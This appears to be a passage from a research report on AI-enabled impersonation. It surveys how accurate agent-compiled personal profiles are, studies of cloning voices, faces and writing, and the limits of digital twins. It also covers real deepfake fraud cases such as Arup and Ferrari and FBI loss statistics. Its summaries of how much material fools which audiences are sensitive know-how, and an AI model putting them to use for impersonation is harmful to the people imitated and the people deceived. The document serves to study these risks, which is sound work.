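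Even a low error rate leaves mistakes in a long profile. Casoria and Romano's system extracted about 52 facts per person and got about one of them wrong. Four of the 14 participants complained about incorrect data, and four about outdated content. At the accuracy Chen and colleagues report, a profile of 68 facts contains about five errors. Only 60% of the photographs in their study passed a check for being genuine and showing the right person.

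Models also invent details. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) had models write emails based on the public posts of 200 Instagram users. The posts of a typical user mentioned eight or nine distinct people, places, organisations and the like. The emails mentioned between 17 and 50, most of them made up.

Whether an error weakens a kit depends on what the audience checks. Suppose a bank clerk asks for three facts, and each fact in the kit has a 92% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the impostor has a 78% chance of answering all three correctly. With ten questions, the chance falls to 43%. An outdated address may not hurt the fraud, since some banks ask for a former one. An invented restaurant doesn't hurt it either in an email to a stranger, but could give the impostor away to Dana's sister.

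Errors of identity are different because a single one can make many facts in a file wrong. If the agent has merged two women called Dana Reyes, half the file may be wrong, and a call to the bank impersonating the first Dana will probably fail. That protects her, but the second Dana's address and photograph are now in a file compiled for fraud. If an angry stranger requested the file to find the first Dana's home, no clerk would catch the mistake, and the stranger would go to the second Dana's home instead. An employer who uses an agent to check applicants could reject her because of the error without telling her why. At a 4% rate of mistaken identity, a run of 10,000 profiles would include about 400 of the wrong person.

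### One fact or many?

These experiments show that agents can collect many facts about people cheaply, and that people respond to messages that use them. It is less clear whether combining the facts makes the messages more effective. Testing that would require messages that have the same writer, sender and offer, and differ only in how many true facts about the recipient they contain.

Let *p*₀ be the share of people who fall for a message with no such facts, *p*_A and *p*_B the shares for messages with one fact each, and *p*_AB the share for a message with both. Joining the facts adds something if *p*_AB is higher than both *p*_A and *p*_B. It adds more than the sum of its parts if

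*p*_AB − *p*₀ > (*p*_A − *p*₀) + (*p*_B − *p*₀).

None of the studies above made this comparison. Casoria and Romano list a simpler comparison, between tailored and untailored approaches, as future work.

The closest evidence from real inboxes gives little support to the idea that joining facts about a person makes emails more effective. Heiding and colleagues' human experts sent everyone in their group the same email about joining interdisciplinary research projects. It used little more than the recipients' university affiliation, yet did as well as automated emails based on individual profiles that covered people's projects and colleagues. The researchers plausibly expect that a single email would work less well on a more diverse audience. Participants who received the automated emails were also about twice as likely to say that personal details had made them trust the message. But the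 two sets of emails had different authors, and with about 25 people per group, one click changes the click rate by 4 percentage points. A study would need about 375 people per group to reliably detect a rise from 54% to 64%.

Other results also suggest that one well-chosen fact can do much to make an email convincing. In the study by Kim and colleagues, participants were more likely to think an email was genuine when it matched their specific area of expertise. The emails by Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues each contained only one or two true details about an Instagram user, yet human raters found them less suspicious than real phishing emails. The raters were not the Instagram users, and the researchers did not send the emails to anyone. The users' posts also added little new information after about the first ten. However, the researchers designed each email around a single element, so they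 could not find out whether more true details would have worked better.

Chen and colleagues came closer to comparing rich profiles with thin ones. They showed volunteers job offers, product recommendations and post titles, half based on their agent's full profile and half on a weaker source, without revealing which was which. Volunteers preferred the suggestions based on the full profile 87% to 90% of the time over those based on no information, and 70% to 80% of the time over those based on what an ordinary model with search and reasoning had found. But the weaker sources may have been less accurate as well as thinner, so the volunteers may have been responding to the accuracy of the facts rather than the number of them. The study also measured which suggestions people preferred, not whether they would fall for a fraud.

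Collecting many facts could still matter even if each message uses only one. An agent that has found 68 facts about Dana can pick the one most likely to work, while an agent that has found only her job title can only use that. An experiment that counted only the facts in the final email would not measure this advantage.

Phishing is also an imperfect stand-in for impersonating Dana. The email experiments used facts about a person to fool that same person, who only had to be interested enough to click. An impersonation kit uses facts about Dana to fool her bank, which may ask for three of them in the same call. Two correct answers may not be enough, so combining facts could be essential to impersonation even if it adds little to a phishing email. Of these experiments, only the one by Kim and colleagues had an agent write posts as the person it had researched, and language models judged those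 posts.

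## How much material does a convincing clone need?

How much material an impostor needs to pass for Dana depends on what they want to imitate. With a few seconds of speech, they can often clone a voice well enough to convince strangers. In one recent test of written conversation, a clone built from ten years of a man's private messages fooled his friends only about a third of the time.

Whether a clone is convincing also depends on what the audience is checking. In some experiments, people judge whether a recording is real or artificial, and in others they judge whether two recordings come from the same person. A clone can pass one test and fail the other. For example, a voice may sound human without sounding like Dana.

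### Voices

Older speech software needed hours of recordings of the person it imitated. Newer systems can work from a short sample because they start from a model trained on thousands of other speakers. The model has already learned how voices differ in pitch, accent, pace and timbre, and which of these features stay the same from one sentence to the next. The system converts the sample into numbers that describe those features, then generates speech that fits both the numbers and the words the user has typed. The sample only has to single out one voice among those the model can produce, much as a few facts can single out one person in a city.

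In January 2023, Microsoft researchers drew wide attention to voice cloning from short samples with VALL-E, a model trained on 60,000 hours of English speech that could imitate a new speaker from a three-second recording. Three seconds was the length of the model's input sample. It doesn't measure how often a listener would accept the clone as the real speaker, though people still quote it as the amount a scammer needs.

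For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 Americans with a commercial service, using each person's responses to two prompts. That was probably around ten seconds of speech per person, since the clips played to listeners averaged 5.4 seconds. One group of 304 listeners heard pairs of recordings and judged whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some of the voices were artificial. The typical listener judged a clone and its original to be the same person 83% of the time, compared with 100% for two real recordings of one person and 11% for two different people with similar voices. A separate group of 300 listeners heard single clips and knew that some were fake. They identified 61% of the clones but also mistook 33% of the real voices for fakes.

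In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) made 40 voice clones, each from about four minutes of speech. Fifty listeners judged the clones to be human 58% of the time and the real voices 62% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second experiment, 50 other listeners judged 70% of the clones and 72% of the real voices to be human.

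The two experiments differ in too many ways to show whether four minutes of audio make a better clone than ten seconds. Lavan and colleagues had removed breaths and hesitations, which listeners use as clues, from every recording, including the real ones. They also used only sentences that people had read aloud, while Barrington and colleagues found that listeners judged unscripted speech more accurately.

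The test most like Dana's situation is *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026). Tang and Groh took recordings of 100 public figures from YouTube interviews and podcasts and made each clone from a single recording, about 12 seconds long on average. Listeners thought a clone and a real recording came from the same person 59% of the time, compared with 69% for two real recordings of one person and 26% for two different people.

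Listeners matched clones to the real speaker much less often in Tang and Groh's study (59%) than in the study by Barrington and colleagues (83%), but Tang and Groh's listeners also had more trouble with the real recordings, perhaps because a person can sound quite different in two interviews. On a scale where 0 is how often listeners mistook two different people for one and 100 is how often they matched two real recordings of one person, the clones score 77 in Tang and Groh's study and 81 in the other.

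| Study | Speech used for each clone | Listeners | Took clone and original for the same person | Spotted the fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | Two short recordings | 604 | 83% | 61% |
| Lavan and colleagues | About 4 minutes | 100 | Not tested | 42% and 30% |
| Tang and Groh | One recording, about 12 seconds | 1,290 | 59% | Not tested |

Other studies also find that people spot some fakes and miss many. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, reviewed 12 papers and found that accuracy in many of them was between 60% and 80%. The choice of cloning method alone could change accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, so the length of the sample is a poor guide to how good a clone will be. One paper in the review found that training helps listeners, but *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates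 Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses without making them better at telling real voices from fake ones.

### Listeners who know the voice

Most of these listeners did not know the speakers. Even in Tang and Groh's study of public figures, 78% of the judgments came from trials in which the listener did not pick the speaker's name from a short list.

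People who know a voice have more to compare a clone with. Kanber, Lally and colleagues (2025) found that the brain's responses to a personally familiar voice vary more between recordings than its responses to other voices. They think this reflects a more detailed memory of how the person speaks. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026) had 17 students listen to a virtual character with their lecturer's cloned voice, and 65 followers of an online content creator listen to one with the creator's cloned voice. Listeners in the larger group often recognised the voice but also pointed out how it differed from the real one.

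People who notice a difference in an experiment would not necessarily hang up on a scam call. Kuch and colleagues told people they would be rating a character, and never tried to deceive them about who was speaking. They cite a 2025 experiment with scam calls in which cloned familiar voices could persuade people in emotional situations despite technical flaws.

An older result suggests that people who know a speaker can still be fooled by a clone. Barnekow, Binder and colleagues (2021), in *Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes*, cloned a professor's voice and found that only 37% of more than 100 participants could tell it from the real one. According to Gohsen and colleagues, the participants knew the professor's voice but could also answer "no idea". The 37% therefore doesn't mean that they did worse than guessing. Cloning has improved a great deal since then, and none of these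 studies has repeated the test with a current system and a speaker's close relatives.

Software may be easier to fool than people. Banks use speaker-recognition programs that convert two recordings into numbers and measure how similar they are. Tang and Groh tested 11 publicly available models of this kind. When a model gave a clone and the real voice a high similarity score, listeners were less likely to agree than when two real recordings got the same score. They expect that a bank's system would probably accept some clones that a person would hear as someone else, but they did not test a bank's system, which may include other checks.

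### Faces

A face clone works in much the same way. A model learns from videos of many people how faces move when they talk, and a photograph of a new person supplies the appearance. In 2024, Microsoft researchers presented VASA-1, which made a video of a talking head from one photograph and an audio clip. The company chose not to release it. A single portrait doesn't show how Dana raises an eyebrow or what she looks like in profile, so the model fills in what is typical of other people, and a stranger has no way to notice.

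Barrington and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which people did no better than chance at telling real still portraits from artificial ones. In some studies of talking-head videos, viewers did only slightly better than chance. In a large study of fabricated political speeches, accuracy was 80% or more, probably in part because the speakers were famous.

These figures measure only how well people can tell whether a face is real. The artificial portraits in the best-known experiments showed people who don't exist, so viewers had no original to compare them with. The results don't show how many photographs an impostor needs, or whether a colleague would believe that a fake video was Dana.

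Adding a face can also expose a good voice clone. People whom Kuch and colleagues asked about the virtual characters complained most often about stiff and artificial facial movement. The characters were animated figures, not copies of the speakers' faces, so the result doesn't show how people would react to the best face clones. An impostor can avoid this problem by phoning.

### Writing and conversation

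Only people who know Dana can judge whether a message sounds like her, though strangers can tell whether it sounds human. Kim and colleagues' posts in professors' names, for instance, were judged only by language models that could look the professors up, not by people who knew them.

Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, adapted Alan Turing's imitation game to test whether a machine can pass as a particular person. A judge chats by text with two players under aliases for up to ten minutes. One player is the target, someone the judge knows, who behaves naturally. The other pretends to be the target. The judge then says which player is real.

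The researchers first ran the game with people only. Ten groups of three acquaintances played 30 rounds in total, and the judges picked the real target in 17 of them (57%), which is not clearly better than chance. All the players said they knew each other well, but the game gave them topics such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and ten minutes of typing about such a topic may not reveal much about a person.

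The researchers then built a system to imitate the paper's lead author. It had access to 434,085 messages from ten years of his conversations on six platforms, about 169,000 of which he had written. It also had his results from a 120-question personality test, a description of his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. Twenty friends who had known him for between two and 13 years took part, without knowing that AI was involved.

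The judge chose the system over a friend pretending to be the author in 7 of 10 rounds, and over the author himself in 7 of 20. A perfect imitation would win about half the rounds against the real person, so the system's 35% suggests that it fell short. But with only 20 rounds, the difference could be due to chance. It would take about 85 rounds to reliably detect a gap of that size. The author was also playing two games at once, which may have made him less like himself.

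Only six of the 20 friends said afterwards that they had suspected an AI. Those who noticed something odd often complained that the system overdid the author's style. It used too many emojis and opened three messages with the same greeting. It used one of his favourite phrases early in a chat, although he usually saves it for the end. When one friend called him incompetent, the friend expected him to argue back, but the system didn't. In another game, the real author mentioned a trip to New Orleans that he and the judge had taken together. The system had seen the same exchange but didn't respond to it.

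Impersonation was harder in the game than in real life in one way, because the judges knew that somebody was lying, while most people who receive a message from a friend don't suspect it. It was easier in another way, because the researchers didn't want players to ask questions whose answers would settle the matter at once, such as "What did I give you for your birthday last year?", while Dana's sister could ask that question.

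Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *IMPersona*, also used judges who knew the person, but each judge talked to only one partner and had to decide whether it was the person or a machine. Their best system, a small open model trained further on the person's own messages and given a memory of facts, passed in 44% of the conversations. The best system that used prompting without further training passed in 25%. The judges talked about some topics that called only for style and others that called for personal knowledge. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) gives the question of whether a hot dog is a sandwich as an example of a topic that calls only for style.

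The 44% and the 35% are hard to compare because a judge who sees the real person's messages next to the fake ones has a much easier job than a judge who sees only one or the other. In this respect *IMPersona* is closer to an actual impersonation, since the real Dana won't be in the chat for comparison.

*Individual Turing Test* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that the audience matters. It imitated one volunteer, whose archive of private messages also covered about ten years. Five strangers chose the best AI replies about as often as the volunteer's real ones, or more often, but seven acquaintances chose the real replies most often. The groups are tiny, but both saw imitations of the same person from the same archive, so the quantity of material cannot explain the difference.

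A stranger would rarely have ten years of someone's private messages. In *TwinVoice*, Du, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested how well models do with much less. A model saw an average of 15 earlier posts for each social media user and 30 earlier messages for each group chat participant. It then had to pick the person's real reply from four options. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 76% of the time and GPT-5 71%, compared with 25% by chance. On a smaller set of questions that people also tried, the human group's majority answer was right 66% of the time and GPT-5 60%.

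Models are better at recognising a person's reply than at writing one. When GPT-5 wrote its own replies, an AI judge ranked them ahead of three decoys 48.5% of the time. The models were best at matching people's vocabulary and opinions, and worst at matching tone and recalling earlier conversations. They scored highest on characters from eight out-of-copyright novels, which may well have been in their training data.

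The results for social media are probably too favourable as well, because the researchers kept the test items in which the real reply resembled the person's earlier posts more than the decoys did. Nobody who knew the users judged the replies, so the study doesn't show whether 15 posts are enough to fool a friend.

### Knowledge and judgement

To pass as Dana in a long conversation, a clone also needs to know what she knows and make decisions as she would. It can look up published facts, such as the name of her old school, but it has to guess whether she would lend her brother-in-law money or cancel a school trip because of the weather.

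Researchers study this question with digital twins, which are language models given data about one person and meant to respond as that person would. Most experiments test twins on survey questions because the real person can answer the same ones.

An AI twin can sound like a person without judging others as that person would. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, built twins of 710 people from questionnaires and excerpts of their video calls with strangers. They then had pairs of twins hold a first conversation and compared the result with the real people's meeting. The simulated conversations predicted how much the pair would like each other almost as well as a transcript of the real call did. But the twins' ratings correctly identified which person liked the other more only 53% to 54% of the time. Further training to make the twins talk more like the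 real people did not improve the predictions, and in a second round it made them worse, partly because the twins began to repeat themselves.

Joon Sung Park and colleagues built the best-known twins from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans, about 6,500 words each. Both the twins and the participants answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Because people don't always give the same answer twice, the researchers asked the participants again two weeks later and used their consistency as the standard. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports that twins with an interview matched participants' answers 83% as accurately as the participants matched their own. Twins that had only demographic information, such as age and sex, reached 74%, nine percentage points lower.

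Other twins look much less impressive. Toubia and colleagues collected more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 people, and Peng and colleagues used those answers to build twins for 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the twins' average accuracy was about 75%, but the average correlation between their answers and the real people's was only 0.20. A correlation of 1 would mean that the twins ranked people perfectly on a question, for example from most to least trusting, and 0 would mean that their answers gave no indication of the ranking.

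### Why the same twin can score 75% and 0.20

Accuracy in these studies measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 is off by one-sixth of the scale and scores 83%.

Suppose half of a group answers 4 and the other half answers 6. A twin that answers 5 for everybody is always off by one point, so it also scores 83%, but its answers don't show who is in which half.

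Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, show that this accounts for much of the accuracy in the research on twins. They write each answer as the sum of two parts:

*x*ᵢⱼ = *m*ⱼ + *d*ᵢⱼ

Here *x*ᵢⱼ is person *i*'s answer to question *j*, *m*ⱼ is the average answer to that question, and *d*ᵢⱼ is how far the person's answer is from the average. A twin can score high on accuracy by predicting *m*ⱼ well, but to imitate an individual it must also predict *d*ᵢⱼ. In the four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, the twins' predictions accounted for only 1.8% to 10.8% of the variation in *d*ᵢⱼ. In all four, predicting the average human answer for everyone was more accurate than using the twins.

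Part of *d*ᵢⱼ is noise that no twin could predict, such as a passing mood. Ahn and colleagues estimated how much from people who answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. About 61% of the variation was stable. Only 6 of those 61 percentage points came from general tendencies, such as giving higher answers to everything. The other 55 came from how a person differs from the average on particular questions. For example, Dana might be stricter than most teachers about homework and more relaxed about uniforms. The twins captured about a tenth of those 55 points.

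More information helped only a little. In Peng and colleagues' 19 studies, the share of the variation that the twins explained rose from 0.1% with no personal information to 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full record of earlier answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than the older GPT-4.1. Twins further trained on people's answers were worse at capturing how people differ from the average on particular questions.

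Lack of material is only part of the problem, because the twins also failed to use some of the information they had. An ordinary statistical model explained 9% of the variation from the same records, about twice as much as the best twin, though it had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to each question.

In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in behavioural experiments. Twins could reproduce the average effect of an experiment while providing little information about which people differed from the average. Randomly swapping the twins' answers between people would not have changed the average. That average may be all a market researcher needs, but it isn't enough for an impostor, who has to answer as one particular person would.

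How accurate a twin appears also depends on which questions researchers ask it. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 held-back questions. Their best correlation was 0.59, about three times the figure Peng and colleagues found. But the held-back questions came from the same survey as the background information, so many of them probably resembled questions whose answers the twins had already seen, whereas Peng and colleagues asked their twins about new experiments. Ahn and colleagues also found that twins did far better on questions about support for policies than on most others, perhaps because the earlier answers had more to do with politics than with the other topics.

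### Does more public data make a better clone?

Kinzinger and Hartmann come closest to measuring how a clone improves as it gets more material. They gave their twins five different amounts of background information, starting with the most informative questions. Accuracy and correlation rose at every step, but the gains shrank once the twins had about three-quarters of the available answers. The background information was survey answers, which a stranger could not find online, and the twins were tested on more survey questions.

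No experiment in this section gradually increases the amount of public data about a person and measures whether people who know her find the clone more convincing. Each voice study uses samples of one typical length. Kim and colleagues varied the model's access to the web, not the amount of public data about each professor. So it is unclear whether 100 forum posts would help an impostor much more than 20.

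### Who would accept a clone of Dana?

The table shows how much material the experiments used and which audiences accepted the results. "Gap" means that none of these studies measured it.

| What the clone imitates | Material in the experiments | Strangers | People who know the person | Close family | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | About 10 seconds to 4 minutes of speech | Usually accept it | 37% could tell in 2021; gap for current clones | Gap | Probably accepts some clones; gap for real bank systems |
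| Face | One photograph for a talking video | Often take fakes for real; gap on whose face it is | Gap | Gap | Gap |
| Writing, from private messages | Up to ten years of messages | Accept it about as often as real replies | Accept it in 35% to 44% of conversations | Gap | Gap |
| Writing, from public sources | 15 earlier posts, or whatever a web search finds | Gap | Gap | Gap | AI judges accept about half to nearly all of it |
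| Judgement | A two-hour interview or over 500 survey answers | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap |

Dana's voice is the easiest part of her to copy. One podcast episode contains far more speech than the 12 seconds Tang and Groh used, and it is the same kind of recording. Her staff portrait is enough to make some sort of talking video, though there is little evidence about who would believe it.

Her forum posts are harder to assess. Eight years of them is a lot of text compared with the 15 posts in *TwinVoice*, but she wrote them for other runners. The systems that sometimes fooled people's friends used private messages, and the author's archive in Wellyanto and colleagues' experiment included conversations with friends and family. A stranger who has read only the forum wouldn't know that Dana signs her work emails with a single initial. A clone based on the forum could get her jokes about knee injuries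 right and still write to a colleague in the wrong tone.

Nothing public about Dana resembles a two-hour interview, and even an interview wouldn't supply a digital twin with most of what makes her answers different from other people's. Those gaps matter in a half-hour talk with her sister about their parents, but much less in a one-minute call about a lost bank card, when her sister has few chances to notice a strange opinion.

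The bank clerk has never heard Dana speak, so an impersonator might not need a clone of her voice for that call. Any woman of about the right age could make it if she knew the answers to the clerk's questions.

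## What do real impersonation cases show about the role of compiled facts?

Experiments show what an impostor could do with public facts about someone, but in the best-documented real cases since 2024, impostors seem to have used few facts about the person they imitated, often just a name, a job and a voice. Police, prosecutors, journalists and intended victims have described these cases, and none of them mentions an AI agent compiling facts about anybody. An agent may still have done so, because they rarely explain how the impostors prepared.

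### Company executives

In January 2024, someone posing as the UK-based chief financial officer of Arup, a British engineering firm, messaged an employee in its Hong Kong office and proposed a confidential transaction. The employee had doubts, but China Daily (2024) reports that they faded when he joined a video call and saw what looked like the finance chief and several colleagues. Everyone else on the call was fake. He made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, or $25.6 million according to Fortune (2024). Dezeen reports that he discovered the fraud when he raised the matter with headquarters.

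Police told reporters that the scammers had found YouTube video and audio of the people they imitated (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). The scammers made the video in advance, and the Hong Kong government confirmed that the employee never interacted with anyone in it, so the fake executives didn't need to know anything the real ones knew. The scammers did need to know who the finance chief was, which colleagues to put beside him and who in Hong Kong could send money. These are compiled facts, but they describe an organisation more than a person, and a company's website or its staff's networking profiles may supply them.

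A similar attempt on the carmaker Ferrari failed in July 2024. Bloomberg reported that an executive received messages and then a phone call from someone imitating the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, including his southern Italian accent. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. Unlike the Arup video, the caller could respond to questions, but the answer to this one came from a private conversation, so an agent searching the web probably couldn't have found it.

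In November 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) announced charges against three men accused of using AI to defraud companies of $129 million. The United States is still seeking their extradition, so these are only allegations. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) reports, from court documents, that the men emailed a company's accounting department in the name of its chief executive and asked for help with a confidential transaction. They also arranged a phone or video call, using AI to copy the executive's voice and sometimes the executive's image. They then referred the employee to a lawyer at a major firm. One of the men impersonated the lawyer too, using a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call".

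A script suggests the men could reuse the same story on many companies with small changes. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Fraudsters allegedly used AI to impersonate CEOs* lists urgency, secrecy and unusual contact from a senior leader as the warning signs. An impostor can create all three without knowing much about the leader.

### Officials and candidates

The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) describes impostors who, since at least 2023, have posed as Cabinet members, members of Congress and other senior officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages. Their targets include the officials' relatives and acquaintances. The impostors open with a subject the target knows well and almost immediately ask to move to an encrypted messaging app. There they may offer a meeting with the president, then ask for money, a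 copy of a passport or an introduction to someone else.

An impostor has to know something about the recipient to choose that opening subject. An impersonation kit can therefore contain facts about both the person to imitate and the person to persuade.

Some of the most useful facts in this campaign were never public. The impostors also ask for a code that gives them access to the target's contact list. In an earlier alert, in May 2025, the FBI warned that the impostors could use contact details from one victim to reach and imitate other people. Neither alert gives the number of victims or explains how the impostors learned which subjects their targets knew about.

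Scammers need even less research to impersonate a political candidate. *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (Markovic, 2026) reports on an FBI warning issued three weeks before the US midterm elections. Scammers use candidates' names, logos and slogans to collect fake donations, and AI helps them produce convincing voices, images and messages. Few of the voters they approach have met the candidate, so personal details would add little. In one scheme, scammers tell people that they are not registered to vote and send them to a fake registration page, where they type in their own details. The FBI described types of fraud and what scammers could do, so its warning isn't evidence that any particular clone fooled anyone.

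### A wife and a journalist

In September 2026, TechRadar's *‘It 100% sounded just like her’* quoted an X user who had received a call that seemed to come from his wife. The caller said she had forgotten her wallet and needed the credit card to pay for petrol. But his wife was at home with him, and she drives a Tesla, which doesn't use petrol. The voice had an odd rhythm but otherwise sounded just like hers, and he wrote that he would have believed the call if she had been out and the story hadn't involved petrol. He didn't record the call, and it is unclear whether the caller used AI.

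The caller apparently knew that the two were a couple and had the husband's number. Better research might have prevented one mistake, since a photograph online could have shown the car. Finding out where someone is at a given moment is much harder, although a scammer who calls enough homes will sometimes guess right.

Compiled public facts played a larger part in a case where the impostor never asked anyone for money. In *An AI slop farm stole my identity*, Kayser-Bril (2025) describes finding a profile of himself on ArchZine, a website full of automatically generated articles. The profile combined his photograph, an accurate biography and a link to his Instagram account with an invented email address, and it credited him with articles he hadn't written. He assumes the site's operators wanted it to look like a news publisher so that Google News would feature it.

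The deception worked on software, though he writes that any human reader would have dismissed the articles at once. Google News picked up the articles, the journalist directory Muck Rack then added them to his profile, and ChatGPT's answers listed him as working for the site. Google refused to remove the articles from its search results, and he spent the equivalent of about two weeks' minimum wage on legal fees before ArchZine took his name off the profile. He also found nine other people whose identities the site had copied, including a chef and a hairdresser.

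This is the clearest example here of someone combining public facts to impersonate a person. But the profile contained only a few items, which anyone could have copied by hand in minutes.

### What the FBI's loss figures count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 1,008,597 complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion. The FBI labelled 22,364 of these complaints "AI related", with losses of $893 million, or about 2% of the complaints and 4% of the losses. The FBI counted AI-related complaints for the first time that year, as KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) notes, so the figures can't show a trend.

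| Type of crime | All reported losses | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (such as fake payment requests from a boss) | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
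| Identity theft | $186 million | $1.6 million | 0.9% |
| SIM swap (tricking a phone company into transferring someone's number) | $17 million | $0.01 million | 0.1% |

The romance and confidence category includes "distress" calls, in which a scammer imitates a loved one in trouble. Victims reported just over $5 million in AI-related losses from these calls.

The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if the information reported mentions AI. This misses victims who never realised a voice was artificial, and the FBI acknowledges that many victims don't know how far AI was involved. It also includes people who wrongly suspect a voice was cloned. A complaint about a fake fund that boasted of "AI trading" would count even if the criminals used no AI, which may help explain why investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI-related losses. The breakdown by type of crime is also incomplete. It adds up to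 13,496 complaints and $799 million, although the FBI assigns every complaint a single type.

The $30 million for business email compromise looks low beside individual cases. Arup lost almost that much in one fraud, and the three men charged in November allegedly took more than four times as much. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the men's alleged scheme lasted over 18 months and had victims in several countries. But the $30 million probably also leaves out some companies that didn't complain to the FBI or didn't mention AI. Hong Kong police received only three reports of deepfake fraud between January and November 2024, according to the city's government.

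beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) summarises an attempt by the Consumer Federation of America to allow for unreported losses. It puts the cost of all online scams and crimes at $148.2 billion and the cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. Both are about seven times the FBI's figures, which suggests that the federation applied a single multiplier. If so, its estimate for AI inherits the problems with the FBI's label.

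More basically, the FBI's figures don't identify cases in which criminals researched their victims first. The FBI sorts complaints by type of crime and adds labels for AI, cryptocurrency and crimes against children, but it has no label for this kind of research.

### Did the facts make the difference?

Compiled facts should matter most when an impostor has to convince an institution. The Standard's *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year* reports that in August 2023 police broke up a group suspected of using stolen identities and AI face-swapping to apply for online loans. A face alone is unlikely to have been enough to get a loan, so the fraud probably depended on matching the face with the right person's details. However, the group was suspected of stealing the identities, not of assembling them from public pages.

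Stolen data usually makes it hard to show that an impersonator relied on public facts. The FBI received 67,456 complaints about personal data breaches in 2025. If a caller knows Dana's date of birth, her bank can't tell whether the caller got it from a leaked file or from her forum posts. Criminals can also get past a bank's questions by deceiving the customer instead of the clerk. The FBI recorded $359.7 million in losses from account takeovers, and beside that figure it cites a warning about criminals who pose as a bank's support staff.

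Facts can also make a story fit the victim's life. The impostors who posed as US officials chose subjects their targets knew well, and the husband who received the petrol call noticed that the story didn't fit. But the Arup scammers succeeded with a video that couldn't respond to questions, and the alleged $129 million scheme used much the same story on one company after another. A familiar voice, a plausible phone number and a demand for secrecy or speed can help a scam succeed without much research.

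These cases show that an impostor can succeed without a detailed file on the person. They don't show how much such a file would improve the odds, because that would require knowing how many attempts failed. In an invented example, criminals make 90,000 generic calls, of which 90 succeed, and 1,000 calls based on compiled facts, of which 10 succeed. Generic calls account for 90% of the victims, but the researched calls are ten times as likely to work (1% against 0.1%). Police would mainly see the 100 successes. Failed attempts tend to become public only when they make a good story, as the Ferrari call did.

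To separate the effects, investigators would have to record what the impostor knew, where each fact came from and whether the victim would have acted without it. They might find the first two in seized computers and chat logs. The third is harder to establish because even the victim may not know.

### Public figures and private people

Most of the people imitated in these cases were executives, officials or candidates. They give interviews and speeches, so their voices and faces are easy to find, and their names carry authority with people who have never met them. Imitating them can also bring in enough money to cover the cost of researching them by hand.

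The men accused in the alleged $129 million scheme are said to have targeted thousands of companies. If that means between 2,000 and 10,000, the alleged total averages $12,900 to $64,500 per company approached, including those that paid nothing. That is far more than the $300 assumed earlier for a profile compiled by hand, so a cheaper profile would have made little difference to whether an executive was worth imitating.

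Criminals usually gain much less from targeting private people than from targeting companies. In the FBI's figures, the average loss per complaint was about $123,000 for business email compromise and $5,900 for identity theft. Many attempts also fail, so profiles that cost little to compile could matter much more when the targets are private people.

So far, the cases involving private people contain little evidence of profiles compiled from scattered facts. ArchZine copied the identity of a hairdresser who was an influencer, but influencers publish their own photographs and biographies to attract an audience. The caller with the petrol story got the car wrong, which suggests that the caller had done little or no research.

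## What does the legal mosaic theory say about compiling public facts?

The mosaic theory is the legal idea that acts or facts that seem harmless one by one can amount to a more serious intrusion when a court considers them together. US courts have argued for decades over whether a collection of facts can deserve protection when none of the facts in it does. A closely related question is whether combining public facts about someone is harmful in itself, which we can't tell from the known impersonation cases.

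### From state secrets to criminal records

Government lawyers were the first to use the idea. They argued that an agency should not have to release even a dull document if an enemy could combine it with others. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court let the CIA withhold the names of institutions where it had paid for research, because those names could help someone work out who the researchers were. The Court wrote that a detail may look trivial to most people but matter greatly to someone with "a broad view of the scene".

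In 1989 the Court used similar reasoning to protect individuals. *U.S. Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* concerned rap sheets, the FBI's lists of people's criminal convictions. The entries were already public, but scattered among courthouses, county archives and police stations. The Court saw a "vast difference" between records that a diligent search might find and a computerised summary in one place, and it let the FBI refuse to release the summaries. The ruling established the concept of practical obscurity in American law.

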